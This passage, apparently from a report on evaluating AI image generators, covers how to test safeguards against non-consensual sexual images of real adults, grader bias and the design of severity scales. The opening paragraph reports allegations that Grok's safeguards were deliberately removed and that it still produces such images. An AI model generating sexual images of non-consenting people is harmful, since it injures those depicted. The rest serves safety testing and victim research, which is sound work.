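- **United States.** Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which owns X and the developer of Grok, on 23 November. The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) reports that the states accuse the company of deliberately removing safeguards to attract users, and allege that Grok can still produce such images. California has been investigating since January.

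### Why tests on celebrities miss private people

Celebrities are convenient test subjects. A model has often learned their faces from its training data, so a tester can ask for them by name, and any grader can recognise the result. But a developer can also block a list of famous names or train a filter on famous faces, and neither measure protects a woman who isn't famous. A text request for a celebrity also doesn't test what happens when a user uploads a photograph, and most of the abuse on X involved editing existing pictures.

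Suppose a service receives 1,000 requests for sexual images of real adults, 300 of celebrities and 700 of other people. It fails on 0.5 per cent of the celebrity requests and 5 per cent of the others. The expected number of failures is 1.5 + 35 = 36.5, an overall rate of about 3.7 per cent. A test limited to celebrities would measure a failure rate of 0.5 per cent.

In this example, celebrities account for 30 per cent of the requests but only 4 per cent of the images. The shares in the Grok study also describe the images Grok produced, not all the requests it received. Testers can't use those shares to copy the mix of real requests, because Grok may have refused requests about some groups more often than others.

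### Testing with volunteers

A tester can measure the risk to private people by recruiting adults who agree to let the model process their photographs. This also avoids making sexual images of celebrities who haven't consented. The agreement should specify the kinds of request, who may see the results, how the team will store them and when it will delete them. Volunteers should be able to withdraw at any point and choose whether to see the images. The tester shouldn't recruit the company's employees, because they might find it hard to refuse.

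The photographs should vary in how easily the volunteer can be identified. Some could show a face, and others only a tattoo or a room that friends would know. Pictures that have never been online are best, because the model can't have been trained on them. The volunteers should also vary in gender, age, skin tone and body type, since a safeguard may work better for some groups than for others.

Many volunteers with a few requests each give more information than a few volunteers with many. Requests that use the same person's photographs tend to succeed or fail together, so they aren't independent. If there are n requests in total, m for each volunteer, and ρ is the correlation between results for the same volunteer, the effective sample size is

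n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ).

If results for the same volunteer have a correlation of 0.05, 1,000 requests split evenly among 20 volunteers give about as much information as 290 independent requests. Split among 100 volunteers, they give about as much as 690. If the model produces no failures, the 3/n rule puts the upper limit on the true failure rate at about 1 per cent with 20 volunteers and 0.4 per cent with 100.

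A cheaper method is to upload realistic portraits of invented adults, since a model generally can't tell whether an unfamiliar face belongs to a real person. This avoids using anyone's likeness, unless a portrait happens to resemble someone. But a safeguard might treat these portraits differently from real photographs, especially if they carry the machine-readable marks that EU law now requires on synthetic content. A tester could use invented portraits for most requests and photographs of volunteers for a smaller set, to check whether the failure rates match.

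### How graders judge the person in the picture

Human graders may rate the same abuse differently depending on who appears in the image. Eaton and colleagues tested whether the public does this by recruiting 1,925 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Each participant saw one of six computer-generated nude images of a Black, East Asian or white woman or man. The three women had identical bodies apart from skin tone, as did the three men, but all six faces differed. The researchers asked participants to imagine that someone had taken a clothed photograph from the person's social media page, used an app to "undress" it and shared the result on the same platform.

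Participants then rated the harm to the person from 1 to 5, separately for making the image and for sharing it.

| Average harm rating | Making the image | Sharing the image |
|---|---|---|
| Woman depicted | 4.17 | 4.22 |
| Man depicted | 4.04 | 4.07 |
| Female participants | 4.23 | 4.28 |
| Male participants | 3.98 | 4.01 |
| US participants | 3.96 | 4.00 |
| UK participants | 4.17 | 4.23 |
| Australian participants | 4.19 | 4.22 |

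Participants rated men in the images as slightly less harmed than women, with a difference of less than a fifth of a standard deviation for making the image. Ratings from male and female participants differed by nearly twice as much. Switching from an all-female panel of graders to an all-male one could therefore change a company's severity scores more than replacing every woman in the images with a man.

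The pictured woman's race made no significant difference overall, but American participants rated the harm of making the image at 3.78 for the Black woman, compared with 4.05 for the East Asian woman and 4.11 for the white woman. They showed no significant difference for sharing the image, and British and Australian participants showed none for making or sharing it. This pattern is too narrow to show a general tendency to discount harm to Black women, but it could still affect a test. If a company used American graders and counted average scores of 4 or more as severe, the same edit would be rated severe for the white woman but not for the Black woman.

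The lower ratings for men may be right on average, since Eaton and colleagues cite evidence that women sometimes suffer more from image-based abuse. But participants knew nothing about how the person in the picture had reacted, so they could only apply a general assumption. A tester who believes that some groups suffer more should publish an explicit weight for that difference, because nobody can check a weight that graders apply by instinct.

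Trained graders with a written rule may be more consistent than the participants, who were members of the public. One safeguard is to ask graders only factual questions, such as whether the image is sexual, whether the request included a real person's photograph and whether a name appears. A fixed formula can then assign the severity. If a company wants graders to rate harm directly, it should use the same panel for every model it compares.

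A company can also check its graders for bias by showing them matched pictures of invented adults who differ only in apparent gender or race, and comparing the scores. By the usual rule of thumb, detecting a gap as small as the one between men and women would take more than 500 independent ratings in each group. Detecting the larger American gap between the white and Black women would take roughly 90 in each group. A team of five graders who each look at a few pictures would be unlikely to detect either gap.

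## Do severity scales rank cases as victims' reports do?

To check a severity scale against victims' outcomes, a researcher needs a grade for each image and a measure of how it affected the person shown. Measures of these effects are scarce. Pak, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Technology-Facilitated Sexual Violence and Abuse*, reviewed 319 studies and found 218 distinct questionnaires and other measures. Of these, 199 (91 per cent) recorded behaviour, such as whether and how often someone had shared or demanded a sexual picture. Five recorded attitudes, four recorded motives, and ten recorded more than one kind of outcome, so at most ten recorded effects on victims.

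The gap looks even wider for image-based sexual abuse. Pak and colleagues put 30 of the measures in this category, and classed 25 as measures of behaviour, four of attitudes and one of motives. Researchers had validated only six of the 30. No existing measure mentioned AI-generated images.

Pak and colleagues counted only instruments about the abuse itself, so their figures leave out general measures of harm, such as a standard depression questionnaire, that researchers can use alongside them. But *Outcomes of image-based sexual abuse among young people*, a systematic review, found just 12 empirical studies published between 2010 and 2024.

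The IBSA Scale, one of the newer instruments, has a name that could mislead a tester. A high score means that a person has been through many kinds of abuse, not that any one image was severe. The scale covers experiences before the age of 18, such as whether anyone took or made a sexual image of the respondent, shared one or threatened to share one. In *Measuring Image-Based Sexual Abuse (IBSA)*, Gewirtz-Meydan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested it on 6,226 young American adults. They checked the scores against friends' norms about sharing images (an average correlation of 0.41), risky behaviour online (0.24) and social connectedness (−0.06), but not against any measure of distress.

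### What the large surveys can put in order

The ten-country survey by Umbach and colleagues is the largest source on adults. It covered five kinds of abuse experienced since the age of 18, and 8.0 per cent of respondents said someone had digitally altered an image to show them nude or in a sexual way. That is far more than the 1.2 per cent who reported a deepfake video, probably because the question about altered images covers any alteration, including of still pictures.

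Among victims of any of the five kinds of abuse, 61.4 per cent reported at least one harm. Damage to mental health was the most common, at 33.4 per cent. Umbach and colleagues broke the harms down by gender and sexual minority status, but not by type of abuse. Separate figures for altered images, threats and sharing would be very useful for a severity scale, but the survey's design would have made comparisons between them unreliable.

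Victims answered the questions about harm only for their most significant experience, which can distort comparisons between kinds of abuse. About three in five victims had been through at least two kinds, so their less serious experiences were left out. In an invented example, 100 victims have each experienced both an altered image and a threat. Every threat has a harm score of 5. Half the altered images score 2 and half score 8, so their average is also 5. Each victim reports only the worse experience, so 50 report an altered image scoring 8 and 50 report a threat scoring 5. Altered images then look much worse than threats, although the true averages are equal.

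Colburn and colleagues avoided this problem by letting people describe several incidents separately. Their 2,833 respondents, aged 18 to 28, reported 4,205 incidents from before they turned 18. In 29 per cent of the incidents, the victim said the effect on their life as an adult was significant or devastating.

A tester can use few of the features that Colburn and colleagues linked to lasting effects. The victim's age in childhood doesn't apply to an image of an adult, and nobody knows how long an incident will last when the model returns a picture. Taking or sharing without consent does apply, but the survey can't isolate synthetic images because, as Finkelhor and colleagues explain, it also used a single question for taking and making an image. Even exact odds ratios wouldn't supply severity weights, because they show how often a feature goes with a severe effect, not how many mild cases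 are as bad as one severe case.

Whether a scale matches victims' reports also depends on which outcome is used. *Adolescent Responses to Coercive Requests for Sexual Images* (Jones, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) used the same survey to study 1,886 incidents in which someone had used threats or strong pressure to get a sexual picture from a minor. Victims called the effect on them significant in 34.2 per cent of the incidents in which they sent a picture and 15.3 per cent of those in which they didn't. They were also more likely to have thought about hurting themselves if they had sent one. But the two groups scored high on a questionnaire about depressive symptoms in the past month at almost the same rate, 13.8 and 14.6 per cent. A scale that ranked the incidents in which a picture was sent as worse would therefore match victims' own ratings but not their current depression scores.

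### Five constructed cases

The surveys support an order for some pairs of image types, but not a full ranking. The five invented cases below show which pairs can be ordered. Everyone in them is an adult, and none of the four real people consented.

- Posted edit: someone edits a photograph of a named private person to show her in underwear and posts it publicly.
- Hidden image: someone makes a realistic, sexually explicit image of a woman he knows and never shows it to anyone. She never learns of it.
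- Office fake: someone shares a crude explicit image of a colleague at work, with "AI-generated" printed across it.
- Invented adult: someone publicly posts a realistic explicit image of a person who doesn't exist.
- Threat image: someone sends a woman a realistic nude image of herself and threatens to share it.

A scale based on explicitness ranks the hidden image, the office fake and the invented adult highest. The threat image comes next because it shows nudity but no sexual activity, and the posted edit comes last. The consent rule gives the four images of real people the same score and the invented adult zero.

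Ranking cases by their consequences requires scoring what happened to each person. The scores here are illustrative and range from 0 to 10 for each kind of harm. The last two columns show the total when one kind of harm counts three times as much.

| Case | Distress at the time | Lasting worry | Losses at work and in relationships | Total | Distress tripled | Losses tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
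| Posted edit | 6 | 9 | 4 | 19 | 31 | 27 |
| Office fake | 6 | 4 | 7 | 17 | 29 | 31 |
| Threat image | 9 | 5 | 1 | 15 | 33 | 17 |
| Hidden image | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Invented adult | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each of the top three cases ranks first under one set of weights. The hidden image and the invented adult rank at the bottom under every set. With equal weights, the cases rank as follows under the three views (an equals sign marks a tie):

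| Case | Content | Consent | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posted edit | 5 | 1= | 1 |
| Office fake | 1= | 1= | 2 |
| Threat image | 4 | 1= | 3 |
| Hidden image | 1= | 1= | 4= |
| Invented adult | 1= | 5 | 4= |

### The order that the evidence permits

The five cases form ten pairs, and victims' reports support a ranking for six. The posted edit, the office fake and the threat image each rank above both the hidden image and the invented adult. Victims who know that someone has shared an image of them, or threatened to, report substantial distress on average. The invented adult can't suffer, and the woman in the hidden image has experienced nothing she could report. Most of the surveys concern real pictures of minors, so ranking even these six pairs means assuming that adults depicted in synthetic images react in broadly the same way.

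Victims' reports don't settle the order of the other four pairs. In the 2021 survey, threats and sharing caused about equal distress, so the threat image can't be ranked against the posted edit or the office fake. The posted edit has a wider audience, but the office fake reaches people the victim sees every day, and no study has compared the two. Knowing who was responsible doesn't help either, because Finkelhor, Turner and Colburn (2023) found that perpetrators the victim knew had as great an impact as online strangers. No victim survey can rank the hidden image against the invented adult, because neither has a victim who could answer it.

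Missing data may not be the only reason so many pairs remain unresolved. The types of abuse may also differ in too many ways to be ranked on a single scale. *Identifying Subtypes of Image-Based Sexual Abuse and their Distinct Incident Characteristics* (2026) sorted the same 4,205 childhood incidents by the kinds of abuse involved and found four patterns: coerced production of images, sharing with someone older, redistribution by peers, and exploitation through threats. The patterns differed in who was responsible, how long the incident lasted, and whether the victim thought that person meant harm.

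The table compares each view with the six pairs that have an order.

| View | Same order | Reversed | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content (explicitness only) | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Consent | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Consequences (outcome known) | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The content scale ranks none of the six pairs correctly. If it also lowered scores for poor realism, the office fake would drop below the hidden image and the invented adult, and all six pairs would be reversed. The consent rule reverses none of the pairs, but it can't distinguish the hidden image from the other three images of real people.

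These counts show how a scale can go wrong, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does, because the cases were chosen to combine properties that make the views disagree, such as a mild image and a wide audience. A content scale might do better on a random sample of real cases.

The perfect score for consequences is also close to circular, since both the values and the six pairs rest on what happened to the victims. A tester doesn't have that information. A realistic explicit image of a private person looks the same whether the user will hide it or send it to her with a threat, so the tester has to give both cases the same estimate unless the request mentions the threat. The tester would rank the posted edit above the hidden image only if they knew that the service posts its output publicly. A tester who knew this but gave less weight to crude or labelled images would rank the office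 fake below the hidden image. Grading by consequences would then get four pairs right, tie one and reverse one. That is still better than the content scale, but its advantage over the consent rule comes entirely from knowing how the service distributes images.

The order changes if the woman in the hidden image finds it on the maker's computer. She then has an experience to report, so her case ranks above the invented adult. If explicitness adds as little distress as the 2021 survey suggests, the posted edit still ranks above her case, because victims worry far more in later years about pictures they know are public. Her case can't be ranked against the threat image or the office fake. Of the five pairs that can be ranked, the consent rule orders four correctly and ties one, while the content scale reverses three and ties two.

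If the childhood IBSA Scale's method of counting abusive acts were applied to adults, it would rank all six original pairs correctly without considering what the images show. The posted edit and the office fake would get 2 points each, for making an image and sharing it. The threat image would also get 2, for making an image and threatening to share it. The hidden image would get at most 1 and the invented adult 0. But six pairs are an easy test, and the count can't distinguish an image that three colleagues see from one that stays online for years.

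### Adding the properties or requiring a real person

A tester who wants to use all four properties of an image has to combine them. The obvious way is to score each one and add the scores. The scores here, from 0 to 3, are again illustrative.

| Case | Explicitness | Realism | Distribution | Identifiability | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posted edit | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Invented adult | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 9 |
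| Hidden image | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Office fake | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Threat image | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 8 |

The invented adult comes second, ahead of three real people. High scores for explicitness, realism and distribution have made up for the fact that the image shows nobody. The alternative is to make a real person a precondition:

score = R × (w₁ × explicitness + w₂ × realism + w₃ × distribution + w₄ × identifiability).

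R is again 1 for a real person and 0 otherwise, and the w's are the weights. The invented adult now scores 0 whatever the weights are. The next table shows how many of the six pairs each method ranks correctly, reverses or ties, first with equal weights and then with one weight doubled.

| Weights | Adding: right, reversed, tied | Precondition: right, reversed, tied |
|---|---|---|
| All equal | 2, 2, 2 | 4, 0, 2 |
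| Explicitness doubled | 0, 4, 2 | 3, 1, 2 |
| Realism doubled | 2, 3, 1 | 4, 1, 1 |
| Distribution doubled | 4, 2, 0 | 6, 0, 0 |
| Identifiability doubled | 4, 0, 2 | 4, 0, 2 |

The precondition does at least as well in every row. Three pairs keep their order under any positive weights: the posted edit, the office fake and the threat image each rank above the invented adult. The posted edit also never ranks below the hidden image in these rows, though the two tie when explicitness counts double.

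The order of the other two pairs depends on the weights. The threat image scores one point lower than the hidden image on explicitness and one point higher on distribution, so it ranks higher only if w₃ is greater than w₁. The office fake scores two points lower than the hidden image on realism and two points higher on distribution, so it ranks higher only if w₃ is greater than w₂. With the precondition in place, a tester can therefore match all six pairs by giving distribution more weight than either explicitness or realism.

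Without the precondition, the same doubling of the distribution weight makes another error worse. The invented adult has a distribution score of 3, so its total rises from 9 to 12, further ahead of the office fake (10) and the threat image (9). The threat image would return to the top only if 2 × w₄ exceeded w₁ + 2 × w₃, where w₄ is the weight for identifiability and w₃ the weight for distribution. With w₃ at 2 and the other two weights at 1, w₄ would have to be more than 2.5.

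A tester could match all six pairs by adding the scores with a weight of 3 for identifiability, but a one-point change in a score could undo the match. If the woman in the threat image were recognisable only to herself, her identifiability score might be 1 instead of 2, and her case would total 10. That is below the invented adult's 12, although the threat might frighten her just as much. A high weight for identifiability also greatly raises the totals of images that name someone, even though being easier to identify isn't always worse for the victim.

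One advantage of adding is that an error changes the score less. If a tester mistakes the woman in the threat image for an invented person, the precondition reduces her score from 8 to 0, while adding reduces it only from 8 to 6. The tester can usually prevent this mistake by checking the request as well as the output.

A second precondition could require that the person depicted, or someone else besides the maker, knows about the image. The hidden image would then score 0, and the scale would rank all six pairs correctly even with equal weights. However, a tester can't observe whether anyone knows about the image, and scoring the hidden image 0 conflicts with the consent view.

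Adding points can also count the same thing twice. *Childhood Sexual Trauma Severity Measurement* (2026) reports that the effects of the trauma's duration and its timing in childhood were partly redundant. Image properties may overlap similarly. A publicly posted image will often carry the victim's name, because the person who posts it wants others to find it. If distribution and naming nearly always occur together, a scale that gives full points for each will exaggerate the gap between public and private images. Only data on real cases could show how large the overlap is.

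### How widely victims differ

Even a scale with the right average for each type of image would often be wrong about a particular person. Among the coercive requests that Jones and colleagues studied, 34.2 per cent of incidents in which the victim sent a picture had a significant effect, compared with 15.3 per cent of those in which the victim didn't. That difference is large and statistically clear. But if one incident of each kind is picked at random, the chance that only the one with the picture had a significant effect is about 29 per cent (0.342 × 0.847), and the chance of the reverse is about 10 per cent (0.153 × 0.658). In the other 61 per cent of pairs, either both incidents had a significant effect or neither did, so this measure doesn't rank one above the other.

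Victims in similar circumstances can react in opposite ways. A Dutch woman told Umbach and colleagues that a man had kept footage of her to himself, and that she didn't think this was a problem. In the Minnesota case, Molly Kelley stopped going to work in person. The two cases differ in important ways, but a grade based on the image would not have predicted either reaction.

Mild reactions were fairly common in that survey. It had no option for people who had suffered no harm, so many of them chose "other" and explained. Umbach and colleagues coded 274 of these explanations, and 74 per cent described no impact. Some respondents said the images had never spread. An Australian man recalled "army boys who were having a laugh". Women were 1.69 times as likely as men to report harm to their mental health, although more men than women said that someone had made an altered image of them (9.4 against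 6.6 per cent).

This variation matters less for testing a model than for judging a single case. A court or a support worker deals with one victim and can ask her what happened. A model that produces thousands of images affects thousands of people, and their individual differences largely average out. But the averages must come from people like those the model's users will target, and selection bias makes that difficult.

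### Who ends up in the studies

Before the full survey behind the 4,205 incidents, people answered screening questions, including how likely they were to send a sexual picture or be asked for one. Those who gave the lowest answers didn't go on to the full survey. This was a sensible way to find victims of image abuse, most of whom had made the pictures themselves. But it is likely to miss victims of synthetic images who never send sexual pictures. If these victims react differently, perhaps because they never expected any sexual image of themselves to exist, the survey can't show it.

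Studies that recruit through the police or support services miss the many victims who never tell anyone. Mitchell, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Image-Based Sexual Abuse*, found that victims had told nobody in 60.8 per cent of the incidents in the same survey. In 36.9 per cent of those incidents, or about 22 per cent of the total, one reason for not telling was that it felt like no big deal. Leaving these incidents out would make the average case look more severe than it is.

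Victims also keep some serious incidents to themselves. Victims cited embarrassment in 52.9 per cent of the undisclosed incidents and fear of trouble with their family in 53.9 per cent. Studies that depend on disclosure therefore miss some serious cases as well as mild ones, and the overall direction of the bias is unclear.

Selection into studies changes the ranking of image types only if it affects some types more than others, and there is some evidence that it does. Of the four patterns in *Identifying Subtypes of Image-Based Sexual Abuse and their Distinct Incident Characteristics*, redistribution by peers had the highest rate of disclosure. Studies that recruit through services are therefore likely to overrepresent victims of sharing and underrepresent victims of threats or hidden creation.

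Explicitness may also affect whether victims come forward. Mitchell and colleagues found that victims who stayed silent were more likely to cite fear of trouble with their family or the police if the content was explicit. This fear could make explicit images more harmful even if they cause no more distress at the time, because a victim who stays silent gets no help. The comparison covers only undisclosed incidents, so it doesn't show that explicit content makes silence more common. Fear of the police probably also depends largely on age, since a teenager may worry that a picture of herself is illegal, while an adult depicted in a synthetic image has less reason to.

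### Average or worst outcomes

Harm varies so much between victims that the ranking of two types of image can depend on which outcomes a scale uses. In an invented example, two types have 1,000 victims each. Every victim of the first type suffers a harm of 5. Among victims of the second, 900 suffer a harm of 2 and 100 suffer a harm of 30, for an average of 4.8. The first type ranks as slightly worse on a scale based on averages, but the second ranks as far worse on a scale based on the worst outcomes.

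Averages are the right choice for a tester who wants to estimate the total harm a model does, because the total is the number of victims multiplied by the average harm. They also suit the probability-times-severity sum, which needs an average for each type of output. But a total counts a harm of 30 to one person the same as a harm of 2 to each of 15 people. The United Nations guidance gives priority to the gravest harms, and anyone who agrees with it has reason to reject treating these cases as equal.

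Grading images by the single worst outcome doesn't work as an alternative. If a threat alone can lead to an overdose, as in one of McGlynn and colleagues' interviews, then almost any non-consensual image of a real person can presumably lead to an outcome that grave. All such images would get the highest grade, and the scale would become the consent rule.

The share of victims who suffer severely is more useful, and it's what Colburn and colleagues measured when they counted incidents with a significant or devastating effect. If a harm of 10 or more counts as severe, the share is zero for the first invented type and 10 per cent for the second. The cutoff still hides some differences, since an effect that was devastating counts the same as one that was only significant. A higher cutoff would separate them, but it would leave fewer cases to compare. By the usual rule of thumb, a study that compares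 two proportions needs about

16 × p × (1 − p) / (difference)²

people in each group, where p is the average of the two proportions. To show that severe effects follow 35 per cent of one type of image and 25 per cent of another, researchers would need about 340 victims of each. For an outcome as rare as 1 per cent against 2 per cent, they would need about 2,400 of each.
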